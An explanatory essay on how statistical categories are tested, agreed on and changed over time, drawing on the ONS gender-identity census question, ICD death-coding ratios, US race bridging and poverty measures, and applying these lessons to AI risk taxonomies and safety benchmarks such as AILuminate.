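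In an interim report, the Office for Statistics Regulation described how the Office for National Statistics (ONS) tested its census question on gender identity. Researchers held cognitive interviews with transgender and non-binary people and talked to others at LGBT+ events. They also tried the question on an online panel and on people whose gender identity matched their registered sex. In 2019 they rehearsed the whole census with about 300,000 households, some in areas where many people's main language was not English. Some respondents found the question difficult, but fewer skipped it than the ONS had expected. This was taken as a good sign, though people can answer a question they have misunderstood.

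The interviews left a gap because the ONS had trouble finding people with limited English who were willing to take part. The ONS had already warned, in earlier work with Statistics Canada, that the idea of gender identity might not translate well.

The census counted 262,000 people, or 0.54% of adults, as having a gender identity different from their registered sex. The ONS and the regulator call this group trans. People whose main language was not English made up 10% of the adult population but 29% of this group, and the regulator's breakdown shows an odd pattern:

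| Main language and fluency | Answered "No" and gave no specific identity | Answered "No" and gave one |
|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.16% | 0.27% |
| Other; speaks English very well | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| Other; speaks English well | 1.36% | 0.68% |
| Other; does not speak English well | 1.60% | 0.67% |
| Other; speaks no English | 1.56% | 0.56% |

Among people who spoke little or no English, most of those who answered "No" left the box blank or wrote something the ONS couldn't classify. The most likely explanation is that many misread the question.

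Counts of rare categories are very sensitive to this kind of mistake. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, 500 of them trans, and one person in 200 misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The census would miss two or three trans people and wrongly count almost 500 others as trans, which would nearly double the count. For a category that covers half the population, the mistakes in each direction would cancel out.

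The ONS defended its figures at first. Its director of population statistics, Jen Woolford, said it had "confidence in our gender identity estimates at a national level" (PinkNews, *ONS ‘confident’ in trans census figures after investigation into ‘overestimated’ numbers*, 2023). The Office for National Statistics (2023) offered other explanations for the pattern. Trans migrants might have chosen Britain for its laws and social acceptance, and someone with limited English might correctly tick "No" but not know how to describe their identity. It also noted that a large survey of doctors' patients in England had found a slightly higher rate, 0.65% against 0.55% in the census. But that survey used a very similar question, as the ONS acknowledged, so people could have misread both in the same way.

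Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, was the most prominent critic. In *Gender identity in the 2021 census of England and Wales*, Biggs (2024) argued that the results were implausible when broken down by geography, language, education, ethnicity and religion. Newham, a London borough with a large ethnic minority population, had one of the country's higher rates of transgender identification, at over 1%.

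Scotland's census, held a year later, provided the best comparison. The form asked, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?", defined "trans" and gave examples. Of those who said yes, 16% gave no codable description, compared with 45% in England and Wales. Scots who spoke little or no English were about as likely to be counted as trans as those whose main language was English (0.47% and 0.43%). In England and Wales, the equivalent group was about five times as likely to be counted as trans as people whose main language was English. The Scottish form also put the question right after the one on sex, which had helped people understand it in Scottish tests, while the ONS had placed its question where it fitted on the page. Because the forms differed in several ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

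Scotland's overall rate was 0.44%, not far below the 0.54% for England and Wales. A rough calculation suggests why the national figure was more reliable than the local ones. If people with other main languages had been counted as trans at the same rate as those whose main language was English, the total for England and Wales would have been about 205,000, or 0.42% of adults. That is a large correction, but the figure stays within the same order of magnitude. In a district where half the residents have another main language, the error could be much larger than the true number.

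On 5 September 2024 the ONS asked the regulator to stop treating the figures as accredited official statistics and to reclassify them as "official statistics in development". The regulator agreed a week later. It considered the national estimate of about 1 in 200 unlikely to be materially misleading but could not say the same of the estimates for some local areas. It criticised the ONS for being defensive and failing to explain the uncertainty, though it found no evidence that interest groups had captured the ONS. It also admitted that it had missed the language problem and that accrediting new figures at first publication had been a weakness in its method.

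Biggs called the figures "irredeemably flawed" in The Spectator's *The ONS finally admits to flawed trans population statistics* (2024). That seems right for places like Newham but too strong for the national total, which could be roughly right by luck if people who misread the question offset the trans people among the 2.9 million who didn't answer. In guidance from March 2025, the Office for National Statistics (2025) accepted that some people might have unintentionally identified themselves as trans.

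The ONS had carefully checked that trans people could find the right box. For a rare category, it is at least as important to check that other people don't tick the box by mistake, but the researchers struggled to recruit those most likely to do so.

### Checking a risk taxonomy against real harms

Someone has to read an account of an AI harm and assign it to a category, whereas people filling in a form can report their own. An AI risk taxonomy can therefore fail because it has no suitable category or because two readers choose different ones.

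The usual way to look for missing entries is to compare the list with recorded incidents. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected the risk sections of model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, from the Hugging Face website. They compared these with the risks in the MIT repository and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. They used the seven MIT domains for all three. The results for five of the domains were:

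| Domain | Risks in model cards | Risks in research | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Bias and models that don't work well together made up over 80% of the risks developers mentioned in model cards, but about half of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. A taxonomy built from model cards would probably give these harms too little space.

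However, the model-card figures are a poor guide to what worries developers. About 85% of the 64,116 cards with a risk section had no real information in it, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Many of the rest were copies, and the comparison counts a copied risk every time it appears.

Incident records have gaps too. Journalists can report a deepfake scam the next day, but a slow loss of jobs has no date and rarely gets recorded as an incident, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Incidents can reveal that a category is missing, but a lack of them doesn't show that a category is unnecessary. For example, the database contains no biological attack, but that isn't a reason to remove biological weapons from a list.

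A missing category will stay hidden if every incident has to be assigned to a listed one. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a check on a well-known list of security risks, avoids this by adding an "out of scope" option to its 20 entries. A biased hiring tool, for example, is a real harm but not a security flaw in a language model, so it should be classified as out of scope. Three language models classify each incident and vote. If all three choose differently, the analysis flags the incident as ambiguous.

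Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, drew up ten categories of AI risk, from cybersecurity to environmental impact, to sort statements in British companies' annual reports. To check whether they had left anything out, they had a language model create its own labels for 100 passages about AI risk. The model processed 96 of the passages and produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates. Jaworski and Sutton merged the labels by hand into eight themes and found that none required an eleventh category.

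This check is useful but lenient. The same people wrote the taxonomy and merged the labels, and two of the eight themes, data governance and model ethics, had no exact match in the taxonomy. The sample was also small. If 3% of all passages concerned a risk missing from the taxonomy, a random sample of 96 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. If 1% did, it would contain none nearly 40% of the time.

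Four of the ten categories never came up as themes. National security's absence is unsurprising, since it is rare in the reports. But operational and technical failure was also absent, even though the model found that risk in 24% of the 2025 reports when it worked from the fixed list. The merging may have hidden it inside another theme. Or the model may find a category more readily when it is given that category to look for, in which case the results partly reflect the list itself.

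### Measuring whether two raters agree

Suppose two people read the same 100 incidents and decide whether each is a privacy leak. The numbers are invented:

| | Rater B: privacy leak | Rater B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: privacy leak | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: something else | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 incidents, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

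κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned the same number of each label at random. Both would then choose "privacy leak" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of cases and "something else" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so *P*ₑ is 0.60 and kappa is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

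Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of how organisations had responded to AI incidents. They agreed on whether "incident investigation" applied in 96.7% of records, with a kappa of 0.88. For "conflict of interest protections" they agreed on 97.0%, but kappa was only 0.17. Between them they put ten records in that category, but they both chose it for only one. The high percentage came from the 290 records that both left out.

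The same thing happened in England and Wales. After the census, the ONS phoned a sample of households and asked the questions again. Overall agreement on gender identity was high because nearly everyone answered "Yes" both times, but agreement was much lower among the people counted as trans. The ONS drew no firm conclusion because that group had fewer than 300 people, and some may not have wanted to discuss the subject on the phone. The ONS got these figures only after publishing the first results.

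A high kappa from a small sample is weak evidence that people will apply the categories consistently. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and one other person classified 20 AI incidents and agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1.00. But two people who agreed on only 86% of incidents in the long run would agree on 20 in a row about one time in 20. One of the two had written the categories, but the other worked from the definitions alone, which makes the result more impressive.

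Raters may find it easier to agree on what harm occurred than on why. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the type of failure. A plausible reason is that news stories usually report who got hurt but seldom explain what went wrong inside the system. The weaker agreement on failures is a practical problem for the AI Incident Database, which, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), hosts taxonomies of both harms and failures and has not chosen a single one.

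When an incident can have several labels, researchers often measure agreement between two raters by dividing the number of labels both chose by the number either chose. If one picks cybersecurity and regulation, and the other picks cybersecurity, reputation and workforce, they share one label out of four and score 0.25. Jaworski and Sutton's model and their human annotator averaged 0.33 on the ten risk categories. They think the model often gave valid labels that the annotator had missed. That may be true, but they had only one annotator, so they couldn't measure how well two people would have agreed. They treat the detailed categories with caution.

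Raters sometimes disagree because a taxonomy's categories overlap. Rao and colleagues' language model matched the MIT researchers' classification 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches were defensible. For example, one risk in the repository is AI-generated content that spreads false information, discrimination and private data. The MIT researchers filed it under discrimination and the model chose misinformation, but a case could also be made for privacy. A rule for choosing between overlapping categories might fix this problem, but better training of raters would not.

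Agreement also doesn't guarantee validity. Three language models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, much as similar wording in the census and the patient survey could mislead the same people both times.

### A trial run for a risk taxonomy

A body such as the EU's AI Office could test a draft list much as the Census Bureau tested its forms, at much lower cost. It might select 600 incidents, including complaints that never reached the news and many cases near the boundaries between categories. Raters would classify the incidents using either the current list or the draft, assigned at random, and both lists would include a "none of these" option. With two raters per incident on each list and ten minutes per case, the work would take 400 hours. The results would also help later in linking figures from the old list to those from the new one.

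Interviews should follow, starting with the incidents raters disagreed on. The raters should include people like the list's eventual users, such as a complaints clerk at a small company, as well as researchers who already know what "loss of control" means. The ONS's experience suggests recruiting the least expert users first, because they are the hardest to find.

The office would have to write fictional incidents for dangers that have not yet happened. Raters' answers would show whether they could recognise an AI-assisted biological attack and tell it apart from an ordinary laboratory accident, but the office would need other evidence to decide whether to put such an attack on the list.

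## Changing categories without losing the trend

Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia in the United States fell 31%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Almost all of that drop came from a change in coding. For deaths from 1999 onwards, the country used a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the list of causes that governments use to code death certificates. Under its rules, officials assigned other causes to many deaths that they would previously have attributed to pneumonia.

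A published figure counts the cases that fit a rule, so changing the rule can change the figure even when nothing else has changed. Usually the world has changed too, so a jump between two years combines both effects. To separate them, statisticians code the same records under both sets of rules, estimate how people would have answered the old question, or publish the old and new measures together.

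### The same deaths under two sets of rules

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect of moving from the ninth edition (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10). They took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. About 80% of the year's 2.3 million deaths were ready in time for their report. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

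*C* = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

Both counts come from the same deaths, so only a difference in coding can make the ratio differ from 1. To compare an older figure with a newer one, an analyst multiplies the older figure by *C*. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982, so the 91,871 deaths recorded in 1998 become 64,144. The 1999 count was 63,686, which is 0.7% below that adjusted figure.

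| Cause | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | If another illness on the certificate led to the pneumonia, coders more often choose that illness |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 1.19 | Coders choose it over pneumonia, and septic shock now counts as septicaemia |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | Wording such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" now counts |

The pneumonia result came from ICD-10's new rule for choosing the underlying cause of death, not from a new definition of pneumonia. A doctor may list several conditions on a death certificate, but the main statistics count only the underlying cause. Someone comparing only the names and definitions of the categories would have missed the largest effect in the table. AI incidents often involve several harms too, so a new rule for choosing the main one could have a similar effect.

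The ratio shows only the net change, so if 500 deaths leave a category and 500 others enter it, the ratio is 1. A ratio close to 1 can also represent a large change in the number of deaths. For heart disease the ratio was 0.986, meaning 8,841 fewer deaths in the sample counted as heart disease. The ranking of causes also changed. Alzheimer's disease was not among the ten leading causes of death in 1996 under ICD-9 but was eighth under ICD-10.

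Double coding can also reveal a rule that works badly. ICD-10 counted a crash as a motor vehicle accident only if the death certificate made clear that a motor vehicle was involved, and this reduced the number of such deaths by 15%. American officials then assumed that a motor vehicle was involved whenever the accident happened on a road, and the reduction shrank to about 2%.

*Comparability ratio*, a page from CDC, the US public health agency, gives final ratios of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease, close to the early ones. Both sets are based on deaths in 1996, however, and a ratio can go out of date. Doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" and similar phrases more often every year. ICD-9 classified most of these deaths as presenile dementia, a category that grew from 11,877 deaths in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. Anderson and colleagues estimated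 that the ratio for Alzheimer's disease would have been at least 1.69 with deaths from 1998, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 with deaths from 1999. An analyst who used 1.55 would have mistaken part of the coding change for a real increase in the disease.

A national ratio may not suit a smaller group either. In its guide *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death*, Wisconsin's health department tells users to multiply the state's 317 septicaemia deaths in 1998 by 1.19, which gives about 377. This works if Wisconsin's doctors fill in death certificates much as doctors elsewhere do. CDC warns that the ratios may be wrong for particular ages, races or sexes, because the mix of causes differs between groups.

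### People who report more than one race

Recoding works when the old records contain enough information to apply the new rules. A census form on which someone ticked one box doesn't show which other boxes they would have ticked, so after the 1997 revision of SPD 15 let people report more than one race, statisticians had to estimate the missing answers.

Health statisticians needed a solution first. They calculate death rates by dividing deaths by population. The 2000 census, which supplied the population figures, let people choose several races, but most states' death certificates still recorded only one. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) therefore estimated which single race people in each multiracial group would have chosen. NCHS's *U.S. Census Populations With Bridged Race Categories* outlines the method, which reduced the census's 31 possible race combinations to the four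 races of the 1977 standard.

The information came from the National Health Interview Survey, which asked people who reported several races which one best represented them. *Bridging Between Two Standards for Collecting Information on Race and Ethnicity* (Parker, Schenker and colleagues, 2004) describes how statisticians used the answers from 1997 to 2000 to fit a model that predicted a person's choice from age, sex, Hispanic origin, region, and the urbanization and racial make-up of their county. They then applied the predictions to the census counts to get the totals right, not to discover any individual's "real" race.

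The model assigned almost none of the people who were both Black and White to the White category in some states, and more than half in others. Splitting every multiracial group evenly would have missed this variation. The national death rates still barely depended on the method, except for American Indians and Alaska Natives, many of whom also report another race.

A hypothetical county shows why that group is so sensitive to the choice of method. It has 1,000 people who report only American Indian, 1,000 who report both American Indian and White, and 15 deaths recorded as American Indian. If the people who report both are split evenly between the two races, the American Indian population is 1,500 and the death rate is 10 per 1,000. In the survey, however, only about 22% of people with this combination who chose one of the two races chose American Indian. With that share, the population is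 about 1,220 and the death rate is 12.3 per 1,000, almost a quarter higher.

The survey has weaknesses as a bridge. About 19% of multiracial respondents in those years gave no single best race, so the model could not include them. In *Building New Bridges*, Liebler (2022) re-estimated the models for 19 overlapping periods between 1997 and 2018 and found that the relationships were unstable, partly because most models relied on only 100 to 300 people. IPUMS, a widely used source of census data for researchers, had withdrawn its older bridged figures in 2014 because they were ageing. But when Liebler compared the old and updated models on 2006 data, most population estimates differed by less than 2%. The largest differences were among people born abroad, especially American Indians.

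Asking the same people both the old and new questions is a better test. Ingram's *Replicating the NCHS Race-bridging Models Using the Census Quality Survey* describes a survey that put the 1990 and 2000 race questions to about 50,000 households, which let NCHS check whether its models held up on other data. This costs far more than recoding a stored form, but it captures changes in what people choose to report.

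### Bridging to the 2024 standard

The combined question in the 2024 standard is harder to bridge. Someone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" has given a complete answer, but under the 1997 standard they would also have been asked for a race. The old models can't supply it because the health survey asked about Hispanic origin separately, and never asked respondents who were Black and Hispanic which description fitted best. Liebler had to put all Hispanic people in one group regardless of race. Middle Eastern answers should be easier to convert, since most Iranians and Algerians in the 2015 test chose "White" on forms without a Middle Eastern box.

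Some commenters on the revision asked for tools to combine data from the two versions. OMB withdrew its guidance from 2000, which had described several bridging methods, and the 2024 standard contains no replacement. In October 2024 OMB wrote that a committee of civil servants from more than 30 agencies would provide bridging programs and advice on coding written answers.

The standard describes three ways to publish answers from people who tick several boxes. One of them counts a person in every group they tick, which gives analysts a simple check on any bridge. If people forced to choose one race would have picked one of those they ticked, the old count of a group must lie between the number who ticked only that group and the number who ticked it alone or with others. In the 2000 census those limits were about 34.7 million and 36.4 million for Black Americans, so any estimate within them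 would be close to the old count. For American Indians and Alaska Natives the limits were about 2.5 million and 4.1 million, so an estimate within them could still be far off.

The next break in the trend may not come as planned. In December 2024 the Census Bureau said in *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation* that the new question would appear in the 2027 American Community Survey and the 2030 census. The Bureau has since dropped the plan for the 2027 survey and proposed to leave race off the census. It could instead take people's race from existing government records, according to Contreras (2026), in *Race questions face new fight ahead of 2030 Census*. Those records contain answers that people gave under different versions of the standard, so the Bureau would need to bridge them before it could count people by race.

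### The rise in multiracial Americans

The share of Americans who reported two or more races rose from 2.9% (9 million people) in 2010 to 10.2% (33.8 million) in 2020. Contreras reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to improvements in the question, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change.

The 2020 form added lines where people who ticked "White" or "Black" could write their origins, and the Bureau recorded more of what they wrote. In the race question, it classified Latin American origins as "Some Other Race". A woman who ticked "White" and wrote "Argentinian" was therefore counted as multiracial, as both White and Some Other Race. In 2010 she would have had no line to write on and would probably have been counted as White alone. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of people with this combination rose from about 1.7 million to 19.3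 million, roughly 70% of the total increase in the multiracial population. The sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao argued in 2024 that the multiracial boom was largely a product of the coding.

The older form may have missed people who thought of themselves as mixed but had nowhere to say so, which would make the 2010 figure too low. More Americans also have parents of different races than before. But a reader can't tell from the two percentages how fast the multiracial population grew. The Bureau could separate out part of the effect by recoding the 2020 answers without the written origins, but this wouldn't remove the new form's effect on which boxes people ticked.

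A similar boom could appear in a database of AI incidents. If annotators could at first give each incident only one label and later could give several, the share of incidents recorded as having multiple harms would rise sharply from zero, even if AI systems had not changed.

### Two poverty rates

The US government has avoided a break in its poverty figures by keeping the old measure and adding another. The official measure dates from the 1960s, when Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, multiplied the cost of a minimal diet by three, because families then spent about a third of their income on food. The government has raised the thresholds with prices ever since. It compares them with a family's cash income before tax, so food assistance, housing subsidies and tax credits don't count.

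In 2011 the Census Bureau began publishing a supplemental measure. It includes those benefits, deducts taxes and the costs of work and medical care, and sets higher thresholds where housing is expensive. The two measures can move in opposite directions. From 2021 to 2022, official child poverty fell slightly, from 15.3% to 15.0%, while supplemental child poverty rose from 5.2% to 12.4%. A temporary expansion of the child tax credit had ended, and the official measure could not reflect either the expansion or its end.

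That makes the official measure a poor guide to anti-poverty policy, but replacing it would also change who qualifies for benefits. Federal law ties the poverty line for many programmes to the official definition. Most states offer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to adults with incomes up to 138% of that line, and children qualify for free school meals if their household income is up to 130% of it. If the government used the supplemental thresholds instead, some families in San Francisco would become eligible and some in rural Mississippi would lose their benefits, even if their incomes stayed the same.

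The officials who designed the supplemental measure said in 2010 that it would not replace the official one or decide who qualified for programmes. Even small changes meet resistance. In 2019 OMB asked for comments on using a slower-growing price index to update the official thresholds. Anti-poverty groups objected that people would gradually lose benefits, and OMB did not make the change. In 2023 a National Academies panel recommended making a version of the supplemental measure the country's main poverty statistic.

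Publishing both measures preserves a series going back to 1959 and shows the effects of benefits that the old measure leaves out. It also costs more and lets politicians quote whichever rate suits them. Both measures have lasted partly because the laws protect the old one, and those laws would be awkward to rewrite even if every statistician preferred the new one.

Legislators who write a measure of AI into law could create the same problem. The EU's AI Act bases its threshold for systemic risk on computing power, but lets the Commission amend the number without a new act. Under California's SB 53, a state department recommends changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The European method is quicker and gives officials more power to change whom the law covers. A law that required a certain score on a named version of a benchmark would be worse than either, because developers would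 have to keep running that version after people had stopped trusting it.

### Versions of MLCommons' hazard list

MLCommons changed the hazard categories in its safety benchmark between April and December 2024. Version 0.5, a proof of concept released in April, had 13 categories. According to the *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, a guide from the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, only seven had tests. These covered violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. Version 1.0, released in December as AILuminate, tested all 12 of its categories and no longer listed elections separately. The AI Alliance describes version 1.1 as also having 12 categories.

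The number of categories only fell from 13 to 12, but the number tested rose from seven to 12, which could easily change a model's overall result. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts in each of the seven original categories and 8% in each of the five that gained tests. With equal weights, its overall rate rises from 2% to 4.5%, although the model hasn't changed. MLCommons could keep the trend comparable by also reporting the average for the original seven, as long as their definitions and prompts stayed the same.

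They did not all stay the same, because the full release came with new prompts and a new system for judging the answers. Nobody could tell from two overall scores how much each change contributed. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem with causes of death. The published tables for ICD-9 and ICD-10 grouped causes differently, so the researchers first sorted the old codes into the new groups. Their ratios therefore measured changes in the coding rules, not in the layout of the tables.

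Grades are harder to convert than percentages. AILuminate grades most models by comparing their share of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. A model with about the same share gets "Good", and one with less than half that share gets "Very Good". If MLCommons adopted a safer reference system, an unchanged model could drop a grade. Readers would need the underlying percentages and the reference system's results to follow a model across several versions of the benchmark.

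MLCommons lost little by breaking continuity with version 0.5, because it had told people not to use that version to judge the safety of real systems. Future revisions will matter more now that companies have begun to publish their grades. MLCommons would also have to do the conversion itself, because it keeps its official prompts private.

Other organisations have linked benchmark versions by running the same model on both. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from a test of fixing software bugs, after reviewers had removed tasks that were unfair or impossible. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33% of the selection. A chart that joined an older model's score on the first version to a newer model's score on the second would have shown a large gain in ability even if the newer model was no better. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the tests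 on its public ranking of open models with harder ones and ran many of the existing models again, which was possible because anyone can download those models.

### A thousand outputs coded twice

An invented case shows how an evaluator might apply a comparability ratio to AI. The evaluator has kept 1,000 outputs from a model it tested last year. Its old category, "privacy leak", covered any output that gave away someone's contact details. The new category, "privacy violation", also covers guesses about sensitive matters such as illness, but leaves out business addresses that are already public. Raters who agree well enough with one another code all the outputs again:

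| | New: privacy violation | New: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: privacy leak | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Old: no leak | 35 | 915 | 950 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The ratio is 75 / 50 = 1.5, which the evaluator can use to convert scores whose outputs it no longer has. Two years ago it published a leak rate of 4% for an older model, which becomes 4% × 1.5 = 6% under the new category. This year's model has a rate of 5% on the same prompts under the new category. Privacy appears to have got worse if the evaluator compares that 5% with the published 4%, but it appears to have improved once the older score is converted to 6%.

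But a ratio based on so few leaks is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.9, so the converted score could be from 4.8% to 7.4%, even before allowing for chance in the two scores. This year's 5% is within that range, so the evaluator can't say that privacy has improved. With 10,000 outputs in the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 5.6% and 6.4%.

A larger sample wouldn't help if the older model failed in a different way. Suppose it gave away contact details in 40 of 1,000 outputs, eight of which contained only business addresses, and made only four guesses about illness. Its true rate under the new category would be 3.6%, not 6%, so this year's 5% would be worse. The 1996 ratio for Alzheimer's disease was unreliable three years later for the same reason. Language models can differ from one another much more than death certificates do from one year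 to the next, so an evaluator should calculate separate ratios for several models before applying one to a model whose outputs are gone.

### What evaluators need to keep

The example needed only stored outputs because nothing had changed except the definition. Other changes require more:

| What changes | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The definition of a category | The old outputs and the prompts that produced them |
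| The prompts | Access to the old models, to run them on the new prompts |
| The grader, whether a person or an AI model | The old outputs, the grading instructions and, if possible, the old grader |
| The test conditions, such as the tools a model may use | Access to the old models and a record of the old conditions |

A table of scores is not enough to preserve a trend when categories change, because nobody can reclassify a percentage. Even careful archivists lose some of the underlying data. Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File* describes a final collection of 2.3 million double-coded deaths. Of these, 21,290 (0.9%) have no usable ICD-10 code, because someone had lost the original input files or later corrections had never reached them. The loss did little harm, and Miniño and Anderson left those records in the file so that users could check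 whether they differed from the rest.

Access to old models is the hardest to secure. Companies regularly withdraw models from their services, sometimes within two years of release, and an outside evaluator can't run a model that no one offers. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The promise makes a later test possible, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to run one. A regulator or a testing agreement could require companies to make a withdrawn model available for a few days whenever an important benchmark changes.

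The archive carries risks. Outputs from a test for biological weapons may contain dangerous instructions, and outputs from a privacy test may contain real addresses. Deleting them promptly would be safer, but then nobody could recode them. Statistical agencies have dealt with a similar conflict for decades by restricting access to confidential records. Liebler, for instance, had to work in a secure federal research centre to use the survey's county data. An evaluator could restrict access to its most dangerous outputs in the same way and keep only a random sample of the rest.

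### When to start a new series

A conversion isn't worth making if its error is larger than the trend it is meant to preserve. This often happens with small categories. In the 1996 sample, coders attributed 98 deaths to nutritional deficiencies other than malnutrition under ICD-9 and 608 under ICD-10, a ratio of 6.2 with a margin of error from 5.0 to 7.4. A ratio this large mostly shows that the two categories cover different things. If the old list had no equivalent category, the ratio would have a zero denominator and be undefined.

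A clean break is also better when the old figures were wrong. If a future census of England and Wales uses a clearer question on gender identity, converting its results to match the 2021 figures would carry forward the errors from people misunderstanding the old question. The same applies to a benchmark whose questions have leaked into the models' training data.

A company with an embarrassing trend may welcome a new version of a test because it makes the old scores incomparable, while one with a flattering trend may keep using a test that is no longer useful. Before seeing the new results, the publisher should therefore say whether it will convert the old ones. If it starts a new series instead, it should mark the break on every chart and keep the old series available.

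The EU's AI Office will face this choice if it adds discrimination to the code's compulsory risks at the next review. Companies have had to report on four named risks since 2025, so their tallies will contain no consistent count of discrimination to use as a baseline. If they have kept their models' prompts and outputs, the office could ask them to recode a sample and estimate how common discrimination was before the change.

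## Recognising and limiting capture

A standard is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those in power or those being measured, against its stated purpose. For example, a company might adopt a new test to escape an embarrassing trend, or a government might change an official category for the same reason. Either change harms the people who rely on the results. The losing side of a revision often alleges capture, but checking the allegation first requires distinguishing capture from lawful politics, ordinary lobbying and falsification.

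### Politics, lobbying and false figures

Elected governments are entitled to decide what a statistic is for. Until 1970 the census almost never assigned soldiers stationed abroad to a state. During the Vietnam War the Census Bureau began counting them in their home states, and in 1990 it extended the practice to all overseas employees of the Defense Department, according to its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives as a result, and the Supreme Court upheld the change. Officials had to make a political judgement, because no survey could have established whether a soldier in Germany should count towards Ohio's population, and they made it openly, under powers that Congress had given them.

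Lobbying is an attempt to persuade the decision-maker. The seven thousand postcards about Native Hawaiians in 1997 were lobbying, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) accepted the senders' argument but refused the remedy they wanted. On its website for the 2024 revision, OMB lists the goals of SPD 15 as comparable figures across agencies and the best possible data. A separate Pacific Islander category served the goal of better data, regardless of who asked for it. Lobbying becomes capture when a group gets its way even though this defeats the standard's purpose, or when the group gets to write the standard itself.

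Falsification changes the published number without changing the category. In early 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. For several years afterwards official inflation was usually around 10% or lower, while private economists estimated inflation at above 20%. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found a rate nearly three times the official one. The government defended its figures and fined economists who published their own. The lower official figures also reduced what it owed on bonds linked to the index. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, the first time it had done this to a member.

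Cavallo could show that the official inflation figure was wrong by measuring the same thing, because nobody had changed the definition of inflation. Capture of a category is harder to expose, because every figure published afterwards may be accurate. If a health ministry stopped recording deaths in prison separately, its total for all deaths would still be right, so an outsider who checked it would find no error.

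### Four warning signs

Direct evidence of motive is rare, so outsiders mostly have to judge by how officials reached their decision. It is suspicious if they skipped the usual procedure, didn't test the change, gave people little time to comment, or offered reasons that don't fit what they did.

The first three signs often have innocent explanations. A new government may be in a hurry, and a small change of wording may not deserve a field test. A stated reason that doesn't fit the change is stronger evidence of capture, because officials who believe in their real reason can normally state it.

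Poor consultation is also more worrying when the body making the change has a stake in the result. In 2023 the Census Bureau consulted disabled people late and left the expected fall in the disability rate out of its notice. This was bad consultation, but the Bureau had run a large field test, its reasons fitted the change, and it had little to gain from a lower rate.

### The stalled review and the citizenship question

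OMB had planned to decide on its earlier revision of SPD 15 by December 2017, but the date passed without an announcement. In January 2018 the Census Bureau said it would keep separate questions on race and Hispanic origin in the 2020 census because OMB had not changed the standard. According to NPR, the first Trump administration stalled the process.

The proposals had been through the 2015 test and a public consultation, so two of the signs were absent. But OMB never took the last step of the procedure, which was to publish a decision with reasons. A government may lawfully leave a standard as it is, and officials may have worried about cost or the deadline for giving Congress the 2020 questions. They may also have disliked the new categories. Nobody can check whether OMB's reason fitted, so the episode is weak evidence of capture. It still meant that the 2020 census used questions the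 Bureau already knew worked badly for millions of Hispanic people.

The citizenship question left much more evidence. In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Heritage Foundation's *Eliminating Identity Politics from the U.S. Census* (2018) defended the decision, pointing out that earlier censuses had asked about citizenship and that the American Community Survey put the same question to about 3.5 million households a year. It also argued that citizenship matters more than race in drawing voting districts.

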